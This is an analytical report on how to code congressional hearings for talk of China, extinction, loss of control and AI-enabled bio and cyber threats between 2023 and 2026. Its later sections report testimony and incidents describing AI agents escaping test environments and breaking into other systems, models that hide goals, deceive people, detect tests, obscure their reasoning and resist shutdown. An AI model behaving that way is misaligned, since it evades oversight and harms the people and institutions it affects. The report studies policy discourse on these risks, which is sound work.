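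Roll Call found in 2026 that both parties use the race with China to justify opposite policies, and the May 2025 transcript contains several examples. Pallone, a Democrat, accused the Trump administration of weakening measures that help American businesses compete with China. Kevin Mullin, another Democrat, said the real threat to American leadership in AI was inaction, because people will not trust systems without guardrails. Kak wanted competition to raise quality and security. Bhargava, the investor, agreed with Trahan that research funding and skilled immigration matter, and said that attracting the world's smartest people is one of America's biggest advantages over China.

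Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, even cited China as an example of regulatory certainty. She pointed out that its 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, then asked whether American developers could count on the same certainty. Thierer replied that China has its own values of "control, surveillance, censorship", and that the American model has to prevail.

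All of these remarks get the China code, so readers can learn little from the China total about what members want. A second column for the speaker's proposal would help, with entries such as "fewer rules", "more rules", "more spending" and "none". A researcher could then report how often speakers cited China to argue for safeguards and how often to argue against them. Without that column, a reader might assume that every mention of China was an argument for moving faster.

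### China and catastrophe in the same sentence

Many speakers discuss China and catastrophe together, so attention to one does not necessarily come at the expense of the other. Beall (2025), in written testimony for the June 2025 China committee hearing, told members that the United States was in two AI races, one with China for commercial, military and political advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time and our own creation", and thought it got less attention because it has no precedent and is harder to understand.

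Coders who treat every "race" as a reference to China would miscode the second half of that argument. They also need to be careful with "Cold War". The phrase recalls decades of fear about nuclear annihilation, but speakers at AI hearings often use it only to mean a long contest. Thierer used it that way in May, as did the speaker who opened the June hearing by describing a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Neither use counts as concern about catastrophe unless the speaker goes on to describe one.

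Speakers can raise China and catastrophe together because a claim about who is ahead is compatible with almost any claim about danger. One speaker may believe that a Chinese system is most likely to escape control, since its developers might take less care. Another may blame the race itself, because each country has a reason to skip safety tests if it thinks the other will. A third may accept that the technology is dangerous but oppose a pause because they think China would carry on without one. These speakers disagree about policy, but a coder should mark all three for both China and the catastrophe they describe.

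Heather's testimony in May came close to another version, in which safety rules increase the danger. He said that Europe's code of practice would force companies to disclose sensitive information to regulators, other firms and competitors, including Chinese ones. He argued that this could enable the misuse of powerful AI systems and would discourage investment. In a few sentences, he linked China, misuse and innovation in a case for less regulation. His testimony would have counted as catastrophic concern if he had named a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid as the likely misuse.

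A single clause can make the difference. Take two invented sentences:

- "If we slow down, China will build superintelligence first and write the rules for everyone else."
- "If we slow down, China will build superintelligence first and won't be able to control it."

The first statement gets only the China code. The second gets the codes for both China and loss of control, even though both speakers want the United States to go faster.

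How often China and catastrophe come up together also depends on the hearing. Of the five opening statements clearly coded for China on 21 May 2025, four were also clearly coded for innovation and none expressed catastrophic concern. Of ten turns hand-picked from the China committee's hearing a month later, six expressed catastrophic concern, and five of those also mentioned China. Because the turns were hand-picked and the hearing was about China, the overlap is weak evidence about hearings in general. But it shows that a high count for China doesn't prove members had stopped worrying about catastrophe. A study of trends should report three figures for each year: the share of turns that mention only China, the share that express only catastrophic concern, and the share that do both. If the share doing both rose while the share expressing only catastrophic concern fell, members would still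 be talking about catastrophe, but increasingly as part of an argument about China.

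## Did talk of extinction and loss of control in Congress peak in 2023?

Nobody has published a year-by-year count of how often extinction or loss of control came up at congressional hearings, so the belief that such talk peaked in 2023 has not been properly tested. The available evidence consists of a few transcripts, some lists of hearing titles, and the impressions of reporters and advocates. It suggests two high points, the first in 2023 and the second in the autumn of 2026, though some of this evidence is thin.

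The online tracker *Hearings* is the nearest thing to a count, but it covers only March 2025 to May 2026. It can't show whether such talk peaked in 2023, because one possible peak came before that period and the other after it.

### The Senate hearings of May and July 2023

The belief that such talk peaked in 2023 owes much to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Richard Blumenthal chaired. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Gary Marcus of New York University and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified at its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023. The transcript contains less about extinction than the hearing's reputation suggests. Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms such as disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud, and said perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.

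Blumenthal returned to jobs when he read out Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machines threatening humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on employment, and Altman answered about employment. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not revealed his worst fear, and Altman replied that it was causing significant harm to the world. The exchange clearly counts as concern about jobs, but it is doubtful whether it counts as concern about extinction, because Blumenthal used the quotation to ask about employment.

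Other turns at the hearing are easier to code. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what reforms they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency and safety tests, such as testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. Kennedy's question gets the extinction code and Altman's answer gets loss of control. Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, powerful and hard to control, but he was mostly talking about unreliable products, which count as ordinary errors under the codebook. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk.

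The subcommittee's next AI hearing, on 25 July, focused far more on catastrophe. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he kept hearing the word "scary" from the public. He described an out-of-control machine that copies itself and perhaps creates pandemic viruses, and said the witnesses had given factual accounts of dangers that might include human extinction. He wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures, including against an AI system that resists any attempt to turn it off.

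All three witnesses discussed loss of control, but they gave it different weight. Dario Amodei of Anthropic divided the risks into short, medium and long term. His long-term risks included models that "might threaten humanity" as they become autonomous, but he spent his spoken remarks on the medium term, mainly on biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio said that human-level AI might be only a few years away, and that five years would be too short to prepare for losing control of something more capable. Stuart Russell said he had worked for most of a decade on how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines could be expected to take control.

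During questioning, Blumenthal described a hypothetical AI that decided by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply, and asked whether countermeasures were feasible. Bengio estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but would not eliminate the risk. Russell compared the field with nuclear power, where the standard had tightened from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million, and said that the science needed for such guarantees in AI was at a very early stage.

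Even this hearing covered more than catastrophe. Josh Hawley, then the subcommittee's senior Republican, named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities. He described a dystopia in which two or three corporations control AI. He also asked Amodei where the chips for AI come from and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply.

Four of the six people who made opening remarks at the July 2023 Senate hearing, Blumenthal and the three witnesses, expressed concern about extinction or loss of control. None of the nine opening statements at the House hearing of 21 May 2025 did. These two hearings can't establish a decline, because they took place in different chambers under different parties, and the 2023 hearing was chosen because it is famous for this subject.

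Catastrophe seems to have been a side issue in the House that summer. On 22 June 2023, a month after Altman appeared in the Senate, the Science Committee held a hearing called "Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, spoke in his opening statement about competition with China. The panel included a venture capitalist and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code and models. The committee had not chosen extinction as the subject, though any member could still have raised it during the questions.

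One of the closed AI Insight Forums, held in December 2023, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Any total for 2023 therefore omits what may have been the most concentrated discussion of extinction in Congress that year.

### Former insiders in September 2024

Leach lists the last of the subcommittee's six AI hearings, held on 17 September 2024, as "Insiders' Perspectives". The evidence is again a transcript.

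Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that the leading companies were entirely serious about building AI as capable as people, and that many people inside them thought success could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". Toner was reporting other people's fears, but she used them to argue for regulation, so the statement counts as her own concern. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, said AI as capable as people might arrive in as little as three years, and that nobody knew how to keep it safe and under control. These warnings from former insiders were at least as explicit as those of July 2023.

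The hearing does not fit easily with a simple decline in interest after 2023. On a strict reading, extinction or loss of control was a main subject at one of the subcommittee's three AI hearings in 2023 (July) and at one of its three in 2024. A looser reading would also count the May 2023 hearing. Six hearings are too few to establish a trend, so a claim that interest had declined by 2024 needs evidence from other committees.

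The series ended when Republicans took over the Senate in January 2025 and Blumenthal lost the chair. Any later fall in talk of catastrophic risk could simply be because he was no longer able to call hearings on it.

### Was there a trough in early 2025?

Three pieces of evidence suggest that Congress talked little about extinction and loss of control in the first half of 2025, but none is a count of what people said. The first is the set of nine opening statements from May. The second is the impression of Adam Thierer, an informed observer but also an advocate, that the debate had moved from fear to competition with China. The third is that Altman proposed a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later he opposed compulsory approval before release.

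A change of witness cannot explain the difference between Altman's earlier and later testimony, as it might in the other comparisons. However, the difference is in the policy he supported, which does not show whether he had become less worried. A person can fear losing control of AI and still think a licensing agency would handle it badly, and by 2025 Altman also had more products that a regulator might delay.

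The tracker is a poor guide to whether Congress was quiet on AI between late March and late June 2025, because it omits at least four relevant hearings. It lists four meetings from late March to 24 June, of which only two are hearings with AI as their stated subject, one about winning the AI race and the other about communications technology. That would be stronger evidence of a trough if the list were complete. The missing hearings include the three in the House at which Thierer testified that spring, one of them on 21 May, and the China committee's hearing of 25 June, where several members and witnesses talked about loss of control.

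The main evidence that the subject returned from June is the China committee's hearing, which has a transcript. The evidence after that is patchier. The tracker lists ten hearings from July to December 2025, excluding a business meeting, on subjects including finance, copyright, health care, chatbots and China. None of their titles mentions extinction or loss of control, and only one, on biosecurity in December, names a catastrophic subject. Titles don't cover everything said at a hearing, as Samuel Hammond's warning at the general hearing in September showed. Still, if committees had regained a strong interest in extinction by late 2025, at least one title would probably have mentioned it.

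### The health committee and the "higher than 20 percent" warning

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) held an AI hearing on 9 October 2025. ACTE's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (2025) lists the witnesses as a Stanford bioengineer, a fellow at a conservative think tank, a consultant, a Boston College professor and the president of a hotel workers' union local. The hearing's title referred to AI's potential to support patients, workers, children and families. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair, talked about childhood cancer research, faster drug reviews and personalised teaching. When he turned to the risks, his example was the testimony that parents had given to a Judiciary subcommittee the month before (Senate HELP Committee, *Chair Cassidy Delivers Remarks During Hearing on AI's Impact*).

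Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of catastrophe at "a lot higher than 20%" on 29 April 2026, at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in the Capitol. One widely available summary wrongly places the remark at a 2025 hearing of this committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) quotes him on the risk of civilisational collapse if AI development goes unregulated. All four panellists agreed that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity was not exaggerated.

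Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-written summary, mistakenly files the panel under the committee. Sanders is HELP's ranking member, which may explain the confusion. The summary also refers to "members" of the committee pressing the experts, gives Hinton's first name as Jeffrey, and calls the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi "Doctor Zhang". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) instead calls the event a discussion with international scientists, and Tsinghua University's I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) calls it a public meeting.

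The three accounts of the panel also differ on the date. Semafor gives 29 April, the Tsinghua institute gives 30 April (it was already the next morning in Beijing), and the machine-written summary is dated 1 May. Software that collected all three might record the panel as three events, one of them a Senate hearing mainly about extinction. The panel belongs on the separate list of informal events because no committee convened it.

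Sanders also said at the panel that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. Read literally, that is wrong, because the July 2023 and September 2024 hearings discussed it at length. He may have meant that the Senate as a whole had never taken it up, which is easier to defend. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, complained similarly that three years of warnings had produced little response from governments. Both remarks are impressions from speakers who were trying to persuade people to act.

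### The House roundtable of 16 April 2026

Two weeks before the Sanders panel, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and think-tank staff. The evidence is a press account on the website of Rep. Dave Min, one of the Democrats who took part. It describes the main exchanges, but readers can't tell from it what share of the discussion they made up.

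The most direct question came from Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, who asked whether anyone on the panel believed that, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but said the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people need to know more about how the models work.

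Crane's question counts as concern, since he presented the danger as something that might be happening. It is less certain that the question gets the extinction code, because "our" could mean humanity or the United States, though Atkinson took it to be about people dying. Atkinson's answer is a dismissal, though he then asked for research without naming a particular danger.

Other members gave unspecified warnings. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set guardrails and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for the effects on people in members' districts. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, instead compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

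The tracker lists a hearing for the same day called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" but does not list the roundtable. A researcher who relied on hearing titles would record that Congress talked about China on 16 April 2026. That might fairly describe the formal hearing, but it would leave out Crane's question.

### The August letter

The formal hearings of early summer 2026 give little sign of a second peak. In June, IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reported that senators of both parties warned that the United States could lose its technological edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards. On 29 July a Senate subcommittee examined AI and the workforce. *Sen. Banks Examines How AI is Reshaping America's Workforce* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, reported that witnesses agreed AI was changing people's tasks more than replacing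 workers outright.

That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, asking him to schedule open hearings immediately with the heads of the largest AI companies. All 19 signers were Democrats. They wanted the executives to testify under oath and independent experts to explain the dangers to the public.

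The lawmakers called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and asked Congress to act before another one led to "a much larger catastrophe". They mentioned hospitals and banks as institutions that AI could endanger, and devoted a paragraph to jobs, citing predictions of unemployment on a scale last seen in the Great Depression. The letter contains neither "extinction" nor "loss of control", but it describes a model that escaped its test environment and roamed the internet undetected for days, so a coder could reasonably give it the loss-of-control code. A stricter coder might object that the signers say only that people hadn't noticed the model, not that they had been unable to stop it.

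That day, 29 lawmakers also signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). The letters are good evidence of interest among House Democrats, though they are not hearings, and they may help explain why later hearings took up the subject.

By mid-September the alarm had spread beyond the signers. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, described senators looking into existential risks and working on a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for and report catastrophic dangers. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, but Johnson warned that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. Ted Lieu, a Democrat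 who co-sponsored a "kill switch" bill, told CNN that people might as well go to an island and "wait for the apocalypse" if they could not turn off rogue AI systems.

That passage would have been easy to code if Lieu had said it at a hearing, but he said it on television. Much of the most striking talk in September also took place outside hearings. According to Stan, the speakers planned for the private Senate briefing on 16 September included Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated one of the incidents. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held dozens of meetings with members in recent weeks. On 29 September Johnson and President Trump met AI executives behind closed doors, although the August letter had requested an open session.

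### The Hawley hearing of 30 September 2026

The next day Hawley chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Press reports and the text of Daniel Kokotajlo's five-minute opening statement show that loss of control was a main subject, but they are not enough to calculate its share of the session.

Kokotajlo told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence by trying to automate AI research. He put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. After that, he said, people would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody gave them and hide it. He feared that if much more capable systems did the same in a year or two, "we may not notice until it is too late".

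He gave three reasons why such behaviour will become harder to detect. Models are increasingly able to identify tests, so good behaviour in a test reveals less about what they will do elsewhere. Their written reasoning, which researchers have used to follow how they reach their answers, is becoming less informative. And they are getting better at hacking, which could help them destroy the evidence. He asked for much more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to perhaps a tenth.

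Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a similar case. Liu reports that he called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning researchers had seen it a year earlier. He said there was no reliable technical solution yet.

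Several passages in Kokotajlo's statement qualify for the loss-of-control code, but he never mentioned extinction. He called putting AIs in charge of building their successors "a recipe for disaster" without describing the disaster. Saunders and Bengio had warned of similar dangers in earlier hearings. By 2026, though, Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn could cite an actual incident, which gave senators who might have dismissed a forecast something to ask about.

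Not all members took up the witnesses' framing. Hawley treated AI agents as products and wanted companies to pay if one crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. This is a concern about serious damage but not necessarily about loss of control, since a company can be liable for an AI system that people can still switch off. Blumenthal came closer to his 2023 position. He backed Hawley's bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI for "adverse incidents", which include loss of control as well as damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Gallego questioned other senators' argument about China and doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents "go crazy".

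A week earlier, Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* on a House hearing about AI governance, led by Ro Khanna, a Democrat. Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. Democrats were in the minority and did not chair House committees, so a researcher should check who formally convened the session before counting it.

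### After the election

In mid-September the House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, so few hearings were likely in October. The AI hearings that can be traced since September all fall in December. Anyone comparing the last quarter of 2026 with the third would need to allow for the election, because a drop in hearings during the campaign would otherwise look like a loss of interest in AI.

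The first two hearings were a day apart and had little in common. On 1 December a subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is "Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery", according to its title on the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) page. The witnesses were two founders of science companies, the head of a veterans' organisation and the mathematician Terence Tao. The title and panel suggest the hearing was about AI's benefits.

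On 2 December two subcommittees held a session on cyber incidents that involve AI (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Burlison, who had marvelled at the automated factories in April, now discussed rogue models. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, he wanted to know where existing laws on fraud and unauthorised access fell short before Congress wrote new ones. Neil Chilson said that if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid "catastrophic harms", the Federal Trade Commission could define a clear duty to reduce grave risks. His reported remarks did not specify the harms, so they are listed as a general warning.

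Burlison used "rogue models" to name a practical problem for lawmakers, alongside ordinary cyberattacks, though the phrase might have sounded like science fiction in a House hearing two years earlier. Members can now discuss AI systems acting outside their instructions without expressing any fear that people will lose control, which makes their remarks harder to code. A keyword search for "rogue" would probably exaggerate the rise in concern since 2023.

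The House Committee on Homeland Security has scheduled a hearing for 10 December. Until it takes place, it is evidence only of what the committee thinks is worth discussing.

### One high point or two?

Coding extinction and loss of control separately changes the results. In the table, "doubtful" means reasonable coders could disagree, and "none reported" means the topic doesn't appear in the available accounts.

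| Session | Kind of evidence | Extinction | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, May 2023 | Transcript | Yes | Yes |
| Senate, July 2023 | Transcript | Yes | Yes |
| Senate, September 2024 | Transcript | Yes | Yes |
| House, 21 May 2025 (opening statements) | Transcript | No | No |
| House, 25 June 2025 | Transcript | No | Yes |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | Press account | Doubtful | Doubtful |
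| Senate, 30 September 2026 | Press reports, one full statement | None reported | Yes |
| House, 2 December 2026 | Press reports | None reported | Doubtful |

Talk of loss of control appears to have had two high points, the first in 2023. The second may well be higher, since by September 2026 the subject had its own hearing and bills in both chambers. Talk of extinction in formal hearings most likely peaked in July 2023, with September 2024 close behind. People who say concern has faded and people who say it is stronger than ever may both be right, if the first group is tracking the word "extinction" and the second the word "rogue".

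However, these eight sessions were chosen deliberately, and the press reports for 2026 could easily have left out a sentence about extinction. A full count would have to cover every AI hearing since January 2023, using the same rules throughout and counting extinction and loss of control separately.

A test of whether this talk peaked in 2023 should also use periods shorter than a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress held 40 AI hearings in the first half of 2026 and loss of control came up as a concern in four of them. In the second half, when an election shortened the calendar, it held ten and the concern came up in six. The share for the whole year would be 20 percent, which could easily be lower than the share for 2023, even though the share for the second half was 60 percent.

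Chance can also affect the result, because committees hold so few AI hearings that one or two can shift it. If concern appeared in 40 percent of 30 hearings in one period and 20 percent of 30 in another, the gap would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 11.5. The gap would therefore be 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for ruling out chance. With 39 hearings in each period, the same gap would exceed that threshold.

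The count would support a single peak in 2023 only if both subjects had a lower share in every later period, including the autumn of 2026. It would support two peaks only if there were a clear dip in early 2025 and a later rise that remained after removing any one hearing. The first to remove would be Hawley's September 2026 hearing. He and Blumenthal were both there and had led the July 2023 hearing together, so the two high points could partly reflect how often the same two senators got to hold a hearing.

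## When do biological weapons and cyberattacks count as catastrophe, and how often are they raised?

Biological and cyber threats are the hardest of the four catastrophic subjects to code, because Congress dealt with both long before it worried about AI. A witness who mentions pathogens may be talking about vaccines or laboratory rules, and one who mentions hackers may mean criminals, spies or the US military's own operations. If coders count every such mention, they will classify nearly every cybersecurity hearing as being about catastrophe, but if they count none, they will miss some of the most alarming testimony.

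### A threshold for mass harm

A biological weapon or cyberattack can reasonably count as a catastrophe if it would kill or injure people on a mass scale, or cause systems that a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals or payments, to fail over a wide area. AI must contribute to the harm, and the speaker must treat that harm as a real possibility. A minimum number of deaths would be a more exact threshold, but speakers hardly ever give numbers.

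Speakers often don't state the scale of the harm, so coders should record whether they stated it or only implied it. A speaker states the scale by describing a pandemic or a region without electricity, and implies it by saying only "biological weapon" or "attack on the power grid". Five statements from hearings illustrate the distinction.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told senators that AI could widen the range of people able to carry out "a large-scale biological attack". This clearly counts as catastrophe because he specified the scale.

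Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that Google had found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. She described no mass harm, so the statement falls below the threshold for catastrophe.

Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs that subcommittee, asked his audience to imagine the Chinese hackers already inside American power and water systems using a model that finds flaws faster than any human team (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He implied the scale of the harm but never said that the power would go out.

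Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation, warned a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 about a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave an enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*, 2025). The cyber code does not apply because the strike would target a rival's ability to retaliate, not anything the public relies on. A coder could fairly object that nobody would launch such a strike as an isolated attack.

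The last statement is from Yvette Clarke, the senior Democrat at a December 2025 hearing on biosecurity. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025) said the country was less prepared than ever for a pandemic, whether the virus was natural or "created by Artificial Intelligence". The statement counts because a pandemic is mass harm and she named AI as a possible cause. But her subject was the Trump administration's health policy, and she said outright that the origin of the virus did not matter. The code therefore records only that she raised the danger, and AI may not have been her main concern.

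### Biology in 2023

In his written testimony, Amodei asked senators to concentrate on risks two or three years away, and biology was his main example. His company, Anthropic, had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could help people misuse biology. Some of the knowledge involved is not in textbooks or on Google and takes specialist training. The study found that models at the time could supply parts of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

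Senators could not check much of this, because the evidence came from a company studying its own product and Amodei described it only in outline. He offered private briefings to senators who wanted more, which was sensible given the subject, but it means the fullest discussion of the risk probably took place off the record. Amodei asked for tighter security around chips and models, compulsory safety tests that put national security risks first, and money for research on how to test. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially.

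Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) put biology in the headline, though people now remember the July 2023 hearing for its talk of extinction. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had already raised similar concerns about biology in Senate testimony that March. In November, Tom Inglesby, a public health specialist, urged a Senate health subcommittee to require developers to test models with serious potential for misuse, and to put a government agency in charge of auditing those models.

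### The biosecurity hearing of December 2025

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held the hearing "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology" on 17 December 2025, within the period Amodei had warned about. Of the 40 meetings in the online tracker *Hearings*, it is the only one whose title names any of the four catastrophic subjects.

Pannu (2025), a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the most detailed warning in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*. She said that general-purpose chatbots could increase the number of people able to carry out a biological attack, and that specialised models trained on biological data could make the worst attacks worse, because future versions might help someone design new pandemic pathogens. She thought the specialised models had received too little attention, and said that developers often release them without basic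 safety checks. AI companies can report their own test results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, but no federal law requires them to.

Pannu wanted Congress to let CAISI define which biological models are dangerous and to give it the resources to track them. She also called for limits on access to a small set of sensitive data, lab safety rules that cover AI-designed organisms, and a law on making synthetic DNA. She said that only a narrow group of models needs oversight, and she devoted a long passage to benefits such as earlier detection of outbreaks.

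Her testimony shows why keyword searches work badly here. A search for "pandemic" would count a passage that mentions pandemics and "widespread loss of life", even though the passage is about how existing safety rules classify infectious agents, not AI.

Matthew McKnight of Ginkgo Biosecurity, which monitors for dangerous pathogens, talked about AI as a defence in the exchanges that the committee published. He described software that analyses DNA from places such as airports to assess whether someone has engineered it. The other two witnesses were probably James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and Fiona Havers, formerly of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Congressional Hearing Database lists both alongside Pannu and McKnight.

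The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* includes three exchanges, all with Republicans. Russ Fulcher asked which parts of a May 2025 executive order would stop "these threats", and Pannu pointed to its call for Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Diana Harshbarger asked whether there were any early warning signs of AI-enabled biological misuse. Dan Crenshaw said people had talked a lot about "all sorts of scary things" and that he wanted to hear about the good parts. His remark suggests the rest of the hearing was gloomier than the exchanges the majority selected.

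Democrats objected to the choice of topic. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, had "very real concerns" about AI-aided bioweapons, but asked why Republicans would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats" and not on a measles outbreak in at least 13 states. He also said that President Trump's order against state AI laws would increase biosecurity risks. His statement counts as raising catastrophic risk because part of it treats the danger as real and implies a catastrophic scale. A coder who relied only on the word "hypothetical" would misclassify him as a sceptic.

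Other committees have discussed biology mainly in terms of competition with other countries. The House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (September 2026) reports that two Republican chairmen asked agencies how they were advancing American leadership in biotechnology while guarding against security risks. Legis1 reported that a subcommittee planned a hearing on biotechnology and national security for 16 September.

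No one has published a count of how often biological weapons come up at AI hearings. In the available transcripts, the subject tends to appear briefly in hearings about something else. Mark Beall and Jack Clark raised it at the China committee in June 2025, and Mitre raised it at the Senate cyber hearing. Ogles said at a June 2026 hearing that AI models without safeguards could help a bad actor build a biological weapon, but nobody there took up the point.

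### Cyber before Mythos

The Senate hearing on 25 March 2025, at which Mitre spoke, is typical of how Congress discussed AI and hacking before 2026. An Armed Services subcommittee held it after a closed session with military cyber officials. Only two senators attended, and the public part lasted 58 minutes. Mike Rounds, the Republican chair, wanted to know how the Pentagon could use AI to attack and defend networks. Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that supply AI to governments, and they talked about unused data, slow purchasing rules and how closely people should supervise automated weapons.

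Mitre was the exception. He listed five problems that AGI might create for national security:

- a decisive new weapon;
- a shift in the balance of power;
- a "malicious mentor" that helps non-experts develop dangerous weapons;
- an AI system acting beyond human control;
- a race that makes war more likely.

He told Rounds that the government should have plans ready for a loss of control. He told Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat, that the government needs tests to show whether a model could help a non-expert design a highly transmissible and lethal bioweapon.

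Rosen came closest to sharing his alarm. She said that if computers fight one another, "the fallout happens to us living here on earth". Her remark about automated war counts as an unspecified warning because she described no particular disaster.

K&L Gates' *AI Updates* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, summed up the hearing's message as "innovate or face an existential threat". The threat it refers to is falling behind rival countries, and the word "existential" does not appear in the hearing transcript. The online tracker omits the hearing, even though the hearing's title contains "Artificial Intelligence".

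Late in 2025, Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director about a report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's AI to attack 30 organisations, largely without human intervention (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). The degree of automation was new, but an attack on 30 organisations falls below the threshold for catastrophe unless it disables something that large numbers of people depend on.

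### The response to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws it found were still unpatched.

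Much of the early response in Congress took place in private, so a count based on transcripts would miss it. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in late April that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed House Homeland Security staff. The committee's members were briefed in May, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the May briefing as a closed session in a planned series of briefings and hearings.

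The most detailed public statement from that spring is a letter of 13 May to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The official text, from the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), lists 35 signers, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, though Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported 32. The signers asked for a plan to handle the flood of newly discovered flaws, wider access to the best models for trusted defenders, and a way to spot sudden jumps in what AI can do.

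The signers wrote that the lesson of Mythos "is not limited to cybersecurity". They warned that models might gain new abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research, and in AI research itself, before federal agencies could adjust. They wanted the government to watch for models that help develop their own successors, also a central worry of people who fear losing control of AI. But they did not use the terms "extinction" or "loss of control", or describe mass deaths or a national blackout, so they only implied the scale. Two of the signers, Gus Bilirakis and Lori Trahan, had raised none of the four catastrophic subjects in their opening statements at the May 2025 hearing.

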